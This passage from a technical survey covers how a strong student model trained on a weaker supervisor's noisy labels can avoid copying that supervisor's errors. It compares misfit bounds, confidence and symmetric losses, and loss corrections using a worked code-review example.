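| Truly negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Truly positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the rule's errors on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones, as the bounds (from a tighter version of the formula) had suggested. The student also did fairly well on reviews the rule hadn't labelled, with error rates of 16% on negative reviews and 29% on positive ones. This is one small experiment, but it is valuable because the theory correctly separated a success from a failure.

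The theorem requires α to be below one half for each true answer. The code reviewer misses 80% of buggy programs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The intuition fails too, because most neighbours of a missed buggy program are also buggy programs that the reviewer missed. A student that treats similar programs alike would then label as correct the few buggy programs that the reviewer caught.

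### Limited labels and limited evidence

A student with the capacity to copy its supervisor may still lack the data to do so. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* considers a student with the same capacity and training method as its supervisor. With m labelled examples, the student can learn about only m directions of the supervisor's behaviour, so it cannot reproduce the rest.

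Xu and colleagues give a formula for a related case, in which the supervisor is a linear model whose weights vary randomly between training runs, with variance B, and the student is a much larger model. If the number of labels is a fraction γ of the number of supervisor weights, the misfit approaches B(1 − γ). With half as many labels as weights, the student avoids half of the supervisor's random variation. As γ approaches 1, the gain disappears. In this account, the student improves because it ends up close to the average of all the supervisors that could plausibly have trained it. Averaging removes the random errors of individual supervisors but leaves the errors they all share.

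Training length can matter in a similar way. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a simple image network trained by an even simpler one. When data was abundant, the student corrected wrong labels early in training, but training for too long could make the student worse.

As labels accumulate, a Bayesian student gives more weight to the hypotheses that predict them well. A student can have all of its supervisor's hypotheses, and even others, and still be unable to imitate it. Suppose the supervisor is undecided between two hypotheses, that a coin always lands heads and that it always lands tails. If it samples each label independently from its 50% prediction, the labels look like the tosses of a fair coin. A student with only the same two hypotheses can't imitate these labels, because it would need a third hypothesis, that the coin is fair.

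Whether the student can fit the labels depends on how the supervisor produces them. If the supervisor picked one hypothesis at the start and labelled every toss accordingly, the labels would be all heads or all tails, and the student would fit them easily.

Failing to imitate the labels doesn't lead the student to the truth either. Suppose we soften the two hypotheses to a 99% and a 1% chance of heads, and 53 of 100 labels are heads. Each surplus head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 99, so a surplus of six makes it almost a trillion times likelier than the second. The student will therefore report a 0.99 probability of heads, even though the surplus arose purely by chance.

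If the student has a hypothesis that matches the supervisor, it will come to favour that hypothesis given enough labels. For the code reviewer, each label favours imitation over honesty by 1.42 nats on average, and the total keeps growing as labels are added. One proposal is to treat labels as weaker evidence. An ordinary Bayesian update treats an observation as certain, while a softer update, called virtual evidence, might only double the odds of what the label asserts. Softening alone delays imitation but doesn't prevent it, so the proposal also limits the total evidence the student can take from its supervisor. Each new label must count for less than the one before, with the decrease fast enough that the sum stays finite.

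If the first label gets full weight, the second half weight, the third a quarter, and so on, all the labels together count as at most two. On average, they can favour imitation of the code reviewer by a factor of at most e^(2 × 1.42), or about 17. A student that initially assigned honest answers 100 times the probability of imitation would still favour honest answers after a million labels.

The proposal is still a sketch, with no agreed way to measure how much evidence a label provides. Limiting this evidence also restricts what the student can learn about its task, since the same labels teach both the task and the errors. Even limited evidence can teach the student a wrong pattern. The result also depends heavily on the starting odds. If imitation starts out more likely than honesty, limiting the evidence from the labels does not change that. The proposal also gives no particular reason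 to expect good answers to unfamiliar questions or to questions beyond human ability.

### Whether inability to copy rewards honesty

The misfit theorem itself contains an answer to this question. The supervisor's error is the distance between the truth and the labels, so it is also the training loss of a student that honestly reports p. Rearranging the inequality gives

loss of the honest report − loss of the best available report ≥ student's error.

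In the two-type example, reporting 0.8 has a training loss of 0.05 and reporting 0.7 has a loss of 0.04, so honesty raises the student's loss by 0.01. For a student that can tell the types apart, honesty raises the loss by 0.05. The increase is much smaller for the restricted student, but it is never negative, and it is zero only when the student's best available report is already the truth, as with the zigzag errors. A restricted student can therefore end up close to an honest report, but only because it cannot produce some reports that have a lower loss. The loss never rewards honesty over a report that fits the labels more closely.

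A developer could still try to make the student unable to imitate its supervisor, for example by training only the last layer. Lang and colleagues suggest making the student as consistent as possible across similar examples while it fits the labels. Charikar and colleagues raise the possibility of looking for supervisors whose labels the student fits badly. All these methods need a student that can express the truth but not the supervisor's errors, and when the supervisor has fixed error rates, even a simple last layer can express both.

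More capable models may make it harder to find a set of functions that cannot fit the supervisor's errors. Mulgund and Pabbaraju saw misfit increase with larger students, which is encouraging, but their supervisor was GPT-2, whose mistakes are probably less familiar to a pretrained model than human mistakes. If one of the student's features already predicts what a person would say, the student can copy that person's answers with a single weight in its last layer.

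## Losses that favour the student's own answer or the likelier label

If a developer can't remove the student's ability to copy its supervisor, they can instead use a loss that is minimised somewhere other than the label prediction q. Such a loss can't be strictly proper for the label, because strictly proper losses are minimised only at r = q. Researchers have mainly tried losses that reward the student for agreeing with its own answer, and losses whose best report depends only on which label is more likely.

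### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues wanted the student to pick up what its supervisor was trying to teach without copying the errors. They kept the log loss on the labels and added a term that rewards confidence in the student's own answer, even when the supervisor disagrees:

loss = (1 − α) × (log loss on the label) + α × (log loss on h).

Here h is the student's current report r, rounded to 1 (yes) if r is above a threshold t and to 0 (no) otherwise. The weight α rises steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, then stays at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The threshold is reset for each batch (a group of examples processed together) so that exactly half of the reports exceed it. This suited the language tasks, which had about as many "yes" answers as "no" answers.

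The idea is older than language models. Burns and colleagues relate it to entropy minimisation, which penalises uncertain predictions and comes from semi-supervised learning, where only some examples have labels. Their loss is also a form of bootstrapping, which *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (2014) describes as training on a mixture of the given label and the model's current prediction.

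With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the true answers more often than with its supervisor. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, stopping training at the best moment, as judged by the true answers, added about 5 points of PGR with the confidence loss, compared with 15 without it. This suggests that the confidence loss led students to learn fewer errors late in training.

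The loss was slightly harmful for smaller students. It also helped little or did some harm on datasets where larger models do worse even when trained on true answers. When the prompt contained the supervisor's answer, the loss gave an average PGR of 4.6%, compared with 0.2% for the plain log loss, though a few tasks improved noticeably.

It makes sense that the accuracy gap between student and supervisor matters, because when they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the student on its own would be right 80% of the time, the supervisor is right 70% of the time, and they disagree on 30% of questions. The student is then right in 20 of every 30 disagreements, so protecting its answers is worthwhile. If the student were right only 72% of the time, it would be right in just 16 of every 30. Protecting its answers would then gain very little, and would also keep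 it from learning from the labels where the supervisor was right.

### What the confidence loss rewards

The two log losses can be combined into a single log loss on the mixture (1 − α)ỹ + αh. Training treats h as a constant, because a small change in r almost never changes the rounded answer. The best report is therefore the average value of the mixture:

- (1 − α)q + α if the student's current answer is "yes";
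- (1 − α)q if its current answer is "no".

In the code-review example, q is 0.185. With α = 0.5 and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the two values are 0.59 and 0.09. Both are stable because a student that reports 0.59 still answers "yes" and one that reports 0.09 still answers "no". Where the student ends up therefore depends on which side of the threshold it starts. If it starts near its belief of 0.9, it can settle at 0.59, which at least gives the right answer.

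The rounding is essential. If the mixture contained the student's unrounded report, still treated as a constant, the report would settle only where r = (1 − α)q + αr, which means r = q. Burns and colleagues also tried a target based on the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities. It gave no improvement because, for a given soft label, the report again stops moving only when it equals the label.

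They also tried rewarding distance from 0.5. For example, subtracting ½(r − 0.5)² from the Brier loss makes the best report r twice as far from 0.5 as the label prediction, capped at 0 or 1. The mild supervisor's 0.66 becomes 0.82, and the code reviewer's 0.185 becomes 0. A term like this makes the student more confident in whichever answer the labels favour, regardless of what it believed at the start. In fine-tuning, rewarding distance from 0.5 generally worked less well than the confidence loss.

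The confidence loss doesn't reward honesty either. The student's expected loss is about 0.68 nats if it reports 0.59 and 0.31 if it reports 0.09. When both reports are stable, the one on the side of the supervisor's likelier label always has the lower loss. A student stays at 0.59 only because training moves in small steps and every small step away raises the loss.

Timing also matters, because a report above 0.5 can sustain itself in this example only once α exceeds about 0.39. With the schedule that Burns and colleagues used, α reaches that value about 10% of the way through training for the largest students and 15% for the others. Before then, training pulls the report towards a value below 0.5. If the student learns the reviewer's blind spot quickly, a fixed threshold would leave its report at 0.09.

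The moving threshold can correct a student that has learned to imitate the reviewer. In the earlier batch, the student's belief is 0.9 for half of the programs and 0.1 for the rest, but an imitating student reports 0.185 and 0.065. Both reports are below 0.5, but the middle of the batch lies between them, so h is 1 for the programs that probably have bugs, and training raises those reports to 0.59. This works because the developer has supplied the fact that half of the programs have bugs, which the labels don't contain.

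For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues suggest calculating the share of "yes" answers from the supervisor's predictions. This reviewer flags only 12.5% of the batch, so at most a quarter of the probable bugs would be above the threshold. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, balancing usually made little difference, although it helped significantly in a few settings.

The loss protects a confidently wrong student in the same way. Suppose the student misreads a library function and starts by giving "bug" a probability of 0.9 on 1,000 programs that are all clean. The reviewer correctly labels 950 of them "clean", so q falls to 0.05 as the student learns. With α = 0.5 and a fixed threshold, the best report on the student's side of the threshold is 0.525, so the student still answers "bug". With α = 0.75, it would settle at 0.75 even if all 1,000 labels were "clean". *L2B* (2022) makes a related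 criticism of bootstrapping, that using a single mixing weight for every example doesn't prevent the student from fitting wrong labels and can also produce poor corrections.

The reports are badly calibrated even when every answer is correct. With the code reviewer, α = 0.5 and a fixed threshold, a student whose belief is 0.51 reports 0.56, and one whose belief is 0.99 reports 0.60. Burns and colleagues measured their students' accuracy, which doesn't show how narrow the range of reports is.

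### Absolute error and the likelier label

Statisticians say a loss elicits a property of an outcome, such as its average or most common value, if reporting that property gives the lowest expected loss. For yes-or-no labels, a strictly proper loss elicits the probability of a "yes". Mean absolute error, the average distance between report and label, elicits the more common label, or mode.

The proof takes one line. If the label is "yes" with probability q, the expected absolute error is

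q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r = q + (1 − 2q)r.

The expected loss is a straight line in r. It slopes upwards when q is below 0.5, so the best report is 0, and downwards when q is above 0.5, so the best report is 1. When q is exactly 0.5, every report does equally well. Olmin and Lindsten (2021) derive the same result in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*.

With the mild supervisor, q is 0.66, so a student whose belief is 0.9 does best to report 1, which is the right answer but with complete certainty. With the original reviewer, q is 0.185 and the student does best to report 0, so it reports that a program is certainly clean when it should report a 90% chance of a bug.

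### Why random errors cancel out

Absolute error became popular for noisy labels because it is symmetric, meaning that the student's losses under the labels "yes" and "no" add up to the same constant C whatever it reports. If the student reports a probability r of "yes", its absolute error is 1 − r when the label is "yes" and r when the label is "no", so C = 1.

Suppose the supervisor is wrong with probability η, whichever answer is true. If a report has an expected loss L on the true answers, then its expected loss on the labels is

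(1 − η)L + η(C − L) = ηC + (1 − 2η)L.

The first term is the same for every report. As long as η is below one half, the second term is a positive multiple of the loss on the true answers, so random errors weaken the training signal, but both losses still rank all reports in the same order.

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that training can tolerate wrong labels for any number k of possible answers, under three conditions. The losses for all k labels must add up to a constant, errors must be spread evenly over the wrong answers, and the error rate must be below (k − 1)/k. With ten possible answers, training would in principle still work if 89% of the labels were wrong.

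Their guarantees are weaker for other kinds of error. If the error rate varies between examples, the result holds exactly only when some student could achieve zero loss on the true answers. Otherwise they prove an upper limit on the student's loss, which can be very loose. With two possible answers, a best achievable absolute error of 0.1 and error rates of up to 40%, the limit is 0.5, which a student could match by always reporting a probability of 0.5. If the error rate depends on the true answer, the result again requires that some student could achieve zero loss. It also requires that, for every true answer, the correct label is likelier than any particular wrong one. The code reviewer, who labels 80% of buggy programs "clean", fails this condition.

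Even where the guarantee holds, it promises only that random errors leave the best report unchanged, not that this report is honest.

### Other losses in the same family

van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, looked for a symmetric loss that is also convex, which means that its graph never curves downwards. Convexity makes simple models easier to train, because training can't get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest point. They let the student output a score v, which can be any number, positive for "yes" and negative for "no". The loss is 1 − v if the label is "yes" and 1 + v if it is "no". They named it the unhinged loss, because it resembles a standard loss called the hinge loss but never levels off.

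No other convex loss is symmetric, apart from shifted or rescaled versions of this one. If ℓ(v, 1) and ℓ(v, 0) are both convex and add up to a constant, each is a constant minus a convex function, so each is also concave. Both losses must then be straight lines. The best score is always as far as possible towards the likelier label, and the loss has no minimum unless the developer limits the size of the scores.

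On hard labels, reverse cross-entropy is absolute error multiplied by a constant. It takes the logarithm of the label, whereas ordinary cross-entropy takes the logarithm of the student's report. A hard label gives probability 0 to one of the answers, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so programmers substitute a fixed negative number A. *NLKI* (2025), a paper on small vision-language models, shows that the loss then equals −A(1 − p), where p is the probability that the student gives to the label. *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) adds this loss to ordinary cross-entropy, with the aim of getting robustness from the reverse loss and effective learning from the ordinary one. Xu and colleagues adjust the mix for each example according to how confident the supervisor's soft label is.

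Reverse cross-entropy can do better on soft labels. The student minimizes it by reporting 1 if the labels' average log-odds are positive and 0 if they are negative. With the reviewer's calibrated soft labels of 0.8 and 0.46, the average is about +0.12 for a program with p = 0.9 and −0.07 for one with p = 0.1, so the student would report 1 and 0, the right answers. Under the ordinary log loss, it would report 0.52 and 0.48. Under absolute error, it would report the median soft label, which is 0.46 for both programs.

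Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, introduced a loss that lies between the log loss and absolute error. If the student gives probability a to the label, the loss is (1 − aᵍ)/g, with an exponent g between 0 and 1. As g approaches 0, this becomes the log loss. At g = 1 it is absolute error. Setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

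log-odds of the best report = (log-odds of q) ÷ (1 − g).

The loss therefore exaggerates the label prediction by a fixed factor. With g = 0.7, a value that Zhang and Sabuncu use, the factor is 3.3. The mild supervisor's labels happen to need roughly this much exaggeration:

| Student's belief p | Label prediction q | Best report with g = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
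| 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

These reports are close to honest only because 0.7 suits an error rate of 30%. If the supervisor made no errors, the same exponent would turn a belief of 0.8 into a report of 0.99. With the code reviewer, it turns 0.185 into 0.007. To get calibrated reports from this loss, a developer would need to know how often the supervisor was wrong.

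Burns and colleagues tried generalised cross-entropy in their weak-to-strong experiments and found no improvement over ordinary cross-entropy. They hadn't tuned it carefully, and their supervisors' errors were not random.

### Giving both labels equal weight

Absolute error fails with the original reviewer because "clean" is the more likely label for every program, even one that certainly has a bug. A simple partial remedy is to give the examples labelled "yes" and those labelled "no" the same total weight. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) shows that, with this weighting and a symmetric loss, the best student is the same as it would be with true answers, if the true "yes" and "no" examples were also given equal total weight. This requires the supervisor's two error rates to be fixed, and true "yes" examples to make up a larger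 share of those labelled "yes" than of those labelled "no", but nobody needs to know the error rates.

The reviewer meets both conditions. In the mixed batch, 80% of the flagged programs have bugs, compared with 46% of the others. The reviewer flags one program in eight, so each "bug" label gets a weight of 4 and each "clean" label about 0.57. For a program with p = 0.9, the weighted votes are 0.185 × 4 = 0.74 for "bug" and 0.815 × 0.57 = 0.47 for "clean", so the best report is 1. For a program with p = 0.1, they are 0.26 for "bug" and 0.53 for "clean", so the best report is 0. The student's accuracy rises from 50% to 90%.

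This amounts to answering "bug" whenever p exceeds the true share of buggy programs in the data. If only 10% of programs had bugs, the student would be certain of a bug in any program with p above 0.1. A student trained with the ordinary log loss could give the same answers if the developer set its cut-off at the share of programs the reviewer flags, 12.5% in this batch.

The method fails when the reviewer's blind spot covers only some bugs. Suppose any bug would be obvious in half of the programs, and the reviewer labels 95% of those programs correctly. The overall share of flagged programs then rises to about 31%. For a subtle bug, q = 0.185 is now well below that share, so the student reports 0 again.

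Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove a similar result for ranking. If a symmetric loss compares pairs of examples and rewards the student for scoring the one labelled "yes" above the one labelled "no", the best ranking is the same on noisy labels as on true ones. A developer could use the scores of a student trained this way to decide which programs to check first, but not to estimate how likely each one is to have a bug.

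### Slow learning

Symmetric losses are often hard to train with. Zhang and Sabuncu trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, using correct labels. Classifiers trained with absolute error reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while those trained with the log loss reached 39.9% in seven.

Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, explain this by comparing how strongly one example can move the student. If the student gives the label probability a, the strength is 1 − a for the log loss and a(1 − a) for absolute error. An untrained model with 100 categories gives each about 1%, so absolute error moves it about a hundred times more weakly than the log loss does. With two categories, absolute error starts out only half as strong. In their tests with correct labels, absolute error reached 91.9% accuracy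 on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, close to the log loss at 93.0%. On CIFAR-100, it reached 9.9%, against 71.0% for the log loss. Adjusting this strength to the number of categories largely fixed the problem.

The same formula shows that absolute error protects a confident student's belief for a while. When the code-review student starts at 0.9, absolute error pushes its log-odds towards the wrong answer about 13 times more weakly, on average, than the log loss does. The student could therefore stay close to its original belief if training is short. As with the confidence loss, this protection doesn't depend on whether the belief is right.

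Some of the apparent robustness of absolute error may therefore come from training that fails to reach the minimum of the loss. Olmin and Lindsten tested this on handwritten digits with random label errors. Networks trained with absolute error from a random start stayed accurate on correctly labelled test images. They then took networks that had already fitted the wrong labels under the log loss and continued training them with absolute error. These networks overfitted much as they had before, and reached a lower training loss than the randomly started networks, which had been stuck in a worse minimum that happened to give better answers.

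### Symmetrised losses in 2026

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, extract a symmetric loss from any loss by subtracting that loss's average over all possible labels. They prove that this is the only way, apart from adding constants, to split a loss into a symmetric part and a part that ignores the label.

Splitting the Brier loss into its average over the two labels and a remainder shows what symmetric losses leave out. The average is ½(1 − r)² + ½r². Subtracting it from the loss for "yes" leaves ½ − r, and subtracting it from the loss for "no" leaves r − ½, which is absolute error with a constant removed. The average is lowest at r = 0.5 and highest at 0 and 1, so it penalises extreme reports. Without it, nothing stops the student from moving its report all the way to 0 or 1.

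Applying the same method to the log loss gives a many-category version of the unhinged loss. Lemire Paquin and colleagues prove that this is again the only convex symmetric loss that treats all categories alike and never rises when the correct category's score rises. They also blended it with absolute error to avoid slow learning. The table gives some of their accuracies on CIFAR-100. In the last column, the errors are between similar categories rather than random.

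| Loss | Correct labels | 40% random errors | 80% random errors | 40% errors between similar categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 77.3% | 47.8% | 14.7% | 45.5% |
| Absolute error | 16.7% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 61.4% | 56.4% | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Unhinged | 74.7% | 59.9% | 21.0% | 42.6% |
| Unhinged and absolute error blended | 74.0% | 65.9% | 29.9% | 42.0% |

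The blend nearly eliminates the slow learning and does far better than the log loss on random errors, but its advantage disappears when the errors follow a pattern. However, the result in the last column depends heavily on how the model is trained. With the learning rate (the size of each training step) held constant until near the end, the log loss reached 49.1% and the blend 65.0%. Ou and Zhang found that changing the learning-rate schedule alone could make a robust loss vulnerable to wrong labels, or make the log loss look robust.

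The blend also did well on labels with real human errors, reaching 59.4% accuracy on a version of CIFAR-100 labelled by people, compared with 56.4% for the best earlier robust loss tested. These results are encouraging for accuracy, but they are weak evidence about a student that already knows more than its supervisor, because image classifiers trained from scratch have no prior knowledge for the labels to override.

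### Accuracy at the expense of calibration

If the student is flexible enough to report q exactly and errors are random, a robust loss gives no better accuracy than the log loss, because q is on the same side of 0.5 as p. The case for robust losses is stronger when the student is less flexible. Van Rooyen and colleagues start from a 2010 result by Long and Servedio, who constructed data on which a simple linear model trained with the log loss does no better than guessing, even though only a small fraction of the labels are randomly wrong. The unhinged loss avoids this failure.

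The table below shows the best reports in the mixed batch, first for programs with p = 0.9 and then for those with p = 0.1, and the share of right answers. For the confidence loss, it assumes α = 0.5, a fixed threshold of 0.5 and a student that stays on the same side of the threshold as its starting belief.

| Loss | Code reviewer: reports | Right | Mild supervisor: reports | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
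| Log loss | 0.185 and 0.065 | 50% | 0.66 and 0.34 | 90% |
| Confidence loss | 0.59 and 0.03 | 90% | 0.83 and 0.17 | 90% |
| Generalised cross-entropy, g = 0.7 | 0.01 and 0.00 | 50% | 0.90 and 0.10 | 90% |
| Absolute error | 0 and 0 | 50% | 1 and 0 | 90% |
| Absolute error, labels weighted equally | 1 and 0 | 90% | 1 and 0 | 90% |

Two of the losses raise accuracy with the code reviewer, and both do so by no longer rewarding the student for reporting a probability, whether of the label or of the bug. Olmin and Lindsten show that this problem is general, because a robust loss must have the same best report on true answers and on noisy labels, so it can't be strictly proper. They also prove that symmetric losses don't guarantee even a weaker form of calibration, which allows a student to be vague as long as its stated probabilities match the frequencies. They knew of no other losses that tolerate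 error rates that vary between examples without an estimate of those rates.

How much the lost calibration matters depends on the decision the reports are used for. Suppose the student believes that each of 1,000 programs has a 30% chance of a bug, and the mild supervisor provides the labels. The student then predicts a 42% chance that each program will be labelled as having a bug. Because that is below 50%, a student trained with absolute error reports 0 for all of them. This is the best yes-or-no answer for each program, and it is right 70% of the time. But a developer who relies on these reports to hold back any program with more than a 20% chance of a bug would ship all 1,000, including about 300 with bugs.

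## Modelling the supervisor's errors and treating the truth as hidden

A developer who knows how the supervisor goes wrong doesn't have to give up the student's probabilities. In the code-review example, the label prediction is q = 0.05 + 0.15p, so anyone who knows the reviewer's two error rates can work backwards from q = 0.185 to

p = (0.185 − 0.05) ÷ 0.15 = 0.9.

A loss can do this calculation during training. The student then does best by reporting 0.9, even though every label still comes from the reviewer.

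### Correcting the loss

As before, a and b are the supervisor's chances of flagging a buggy program and a clean one (0.20 and 0.05 for the reviewer). Take any strictly proper loss ℓ. The aim is to find a corrected loss ℓ* that the training program can calculate from the label, but that equals ℓ on the true answer when averaged over the supervisor's errors. This gives one equation for buggy programs and one for clean ones:

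a·ℓ*(r, 1) + (1 − a)·ℓ*(r, 0) = ℓ(r, 1)

b·ℓ*(r, 1) + (1 − b)·ℓ*(r, 0) = ℓ(r, 0)

The solution is

ℓ*(r, 1) = [(1 − b)·ℓ(r, 1) − (1 − a)·ℓ(r, 0)] ÷ (a − b)

ℓ*(r, 0) = [a·ℓ(r, 0) − b·ℓ(r, 1)] ÷ (a − b).

When the solution is substituted into the first equation, the two terms in ℓ(r, 0) cancel. The coefficient of ℓ(r, 1) is a(1 − b) − (1 − a)b = a − b, divided by the denominator a − b, which gives 1. The second equation can be checked the same way. A student with belief p therefore has an expected corrected loss of pℓ(r, 1) + (1 − p)ℓ(r, 0), the same as its expected loss on true answers, and this is lowest only at r = p.

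Liu and Chen call such losses surrogate scoring rules, and machine learning researchers call the same method backward correction. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extended it to any number of possible answers by multiplying the losses by the inverse of a table of error rates.

Here is the corrected Brier loss for the code reviewer:

| Report | Loss if the label is "bug" | Loss if the label is "clean" | Expected loss |
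|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −4.26 | 1.08 | 0.09 |
| 0.185 | 4.02 | −0.18 | 0.60 |

The last column matches the expected Brier losses on true answers. The correction works even though the reviewer misses four bugs in five, because it only requires a and b to differ.

Dividing by a − b = 0.15 makes the estimates noisier, because it makes the difference between the losses for the two labels almost seven times as large. Estimating the loss of an honest report to a given precision takes about 74 times as many labels from the reviewer as it would true answers. With 1,000 of the reviewer's labels on programs that look alike to the student, the recovered belief has a standard error of about 0.08, compared with less than 0.01 for 1,000 true answers.

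Another problem with the log loss is that its corrected version falls without limit as the report for a flagged program approaches 1 or the report for an unflagged one approaches 0. A student that can memorise individual labels can therefore keep lowering its training loss by making its reports more extreme.

### Correcting the report

Forward correction avoids the negative losses. The student outputs r, and the training program converts it into a label prediction, ar + b(1 − r). An ordinary proper loss then compares that prediction with the label. The loss therefore scores a report of 0.9 as a prediction of 0.185, which makes 0.9 the best report.

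Patrini and colleagues prove that forward correction has the same best report as training on true answers. The guarantee is weaker than for backward correction, because forward correction changes the losses of all other reports. In the code reviewer example, reporting 0.185 instead of 0.9 raises the student's expected log loss by only 0.06 nats under forward correction, compared with 1.21 nats on true answers. Because this difference is small, the student needs many labels to learn to report honestly. Even so, forward correction generally did better than backward correction in their experiments on images and film reviews. They think avoiding the matrix inversion was an important reason.

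### Scoring against an unbiased proxy

Forecasting tournaments have a similar problem when outcomes take years to arrive. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to score forecasts immediately, even for questions such as whether people will reach Mars by 2030. The score is the squared error between the forecast and a proxy, a number that stands in for the outcome. Witkowski and colleagues prove that this rule is strictly proper if and only if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the event's true probability, whatever that probability is.

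Backward correction of the Brier loss does the same thing. It replaces the label "bug" with 0.95 ÷ 0.15 = 6.33 and the label "clean" with −0.05 ÷ 0.15 = −0.33. For the program with p = 0.9, these values average 0.185 × 6.33 − 0.815 × 0.33 = 0.9. They fall outside the range of 0 to 1 that the original rule requires for proxies. The reviewer's calibrated soft labels of 0.8 and 0.46 average 0.52 for this program, so they are not an unbiased proxy.

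Witkowski and colleagues used the forecasters' average prediction, pushed away from 0.5, as the proxy. On 98 geopolitical questions from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, the resulting scores predicted forecasters' accuracy on other questions almost as well as scores based on real outcomes did. The researchers acknowledge that any such proxy will be slightly biased. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used surrogate and proxy scores to pick out the best forecasters in 14 datasets without looking at the outcomes. Averaging only those people's forecasts was more accurate than four existing ways of combining everyone's.

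A slightly biased proxy may be good enough for ranking people who don't know the bias. It is riskier as a training target, because a student that trains for long enough will also learn the bias.

### What the labels leave open

All these corrections need the supervisor's error rates, and small mistakes in those rates can greatly change the recovered belief. If the developer overestimates the reviewer's detection rate as 0.30, the recovered belief falls from 0.9 to 0.135 ÷ 0.25 = 0.54. The table shows what the same label prediction, 0.185, would imply under different assumptions.

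| Assumed chance of flagging a buggy program | Assumed chance of flagging a clean program | Recovered belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.185 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.35 |

The last row is impossible, so the labels rule out some error rates, but the other four rows fit the labels equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. Here q is identifiable from the labels, but p and the error rates are not.

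The first row shows imitation, where a student that treats the reviewer as perfect reports its prediction of the label as its belief. This is a serious problem for any method that learns both the error rates and the student's report from labels alone, because imitating a reviewer assumed to be perfect gets exactly the same loss as reporting honestly with the right error rates. Patrini and colleagues mention an earlier network that learned its error table as an extra layer and needed special penalties and a fixed training schedule to work.

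If the error rates are the same for every program, the spread of label predictions provides some evidence about those rates. A program that certainly has a bug has q = a, and a program that is certainly clean has q = b. Patrini and colleagues therefore train a student on the raw labels and estimate the rates from its most extreme predictions. They prove that this works if the data include an example of each kind whose true answer is certain, and if the student predicts the labels accurately. In their experiments, estimating the rates was the main obstacle to near-perfect results.

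The method fails in the mixed batch, where the student's beliefs are 0.9 and 0.1. The student's label predictions are 0.185 and 0.065, and using them as the error rates would turn the beliefs into certainties. The method fails differently if the batch also contains obvious bugs that the reviewer catches 95% of the time, because the estimated detection rate is then 0.95 and the recovered belief for a program with a probable subtle bug falls to 0.135 ÷ 0.90 = 0.15.

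This second failure matters more because a real supervisor's error rates depend on the question. If every question can have its own rates, we can't infer the rates on one question from the labels on another, and it always remains possible to explain the labels by assuming the supervisor is perfect.

### Verified answers and independent supervisors

One remedy is to have experts verify some answers. Suppose they establish that 200 programs have subtle bugs, and the reviewer flagged 40 of them. The estimated detection rate is 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.03. One standard error higher, at 0.23, the recovered belief would be 0.75, and one lower, at 0.17, it would be above 1. With 2,000 verified bugs, the recovered belief would range from about 0.85 to 0.96 within one standard error. The verified programs also have to resemble the ones that nobody can verify. Bugs that experts can confirm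 are probably easier to find, so the estimated detection rate will tend to be too high for the rest.

Another remedy is to have several supervisors label the same questions independently. Liu and Chen show how to recover average error rates from agreement alone. Suppose three reviewers with the same error rates each check 1,000 programs, 90% of which have bugs, and their errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. On average:

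- each reviewer flags 18.5% of the programs;
- any two both flag 3.625%;
- all three flag 0.72125%.

If π is the share of programs with bugs, these figures are πa + (1 − π)b, πa² + (1 − π)b², and πa³ + (1 − π)b³. The three equations determine π, a and b, and the two rates are 0.20 and 0.05.

The same figures would also arise if only 10% of the programs had bugs and the reviewers flagged 5% of the buggy ones and 20% of the clean ones. Liu and Chen resolve this ambiguity with one bit of outside knowledge, whether the true answer is more often "yes" or "no". They also prove that agreement among four or more reviewers adds no information.

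Three informative labels per question are in principle enough to identify error rates, even when those rates vary from question to question, but two are not. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof of this from earlier work. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) applies the same underlying theorem to items with several different labels, where two of the other labels can replace the extra supervisors if they are independent given the true answer.

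These results describe what unlimited data would determine, and they require some variation in the true answer. If all the programs that look alike to the student have a bug, and each of the three reviewers independently flags 20% of them, the verdicts look the same as they would if all the programs were clean and each reviewer independently had a false-alarm rate of 20%.

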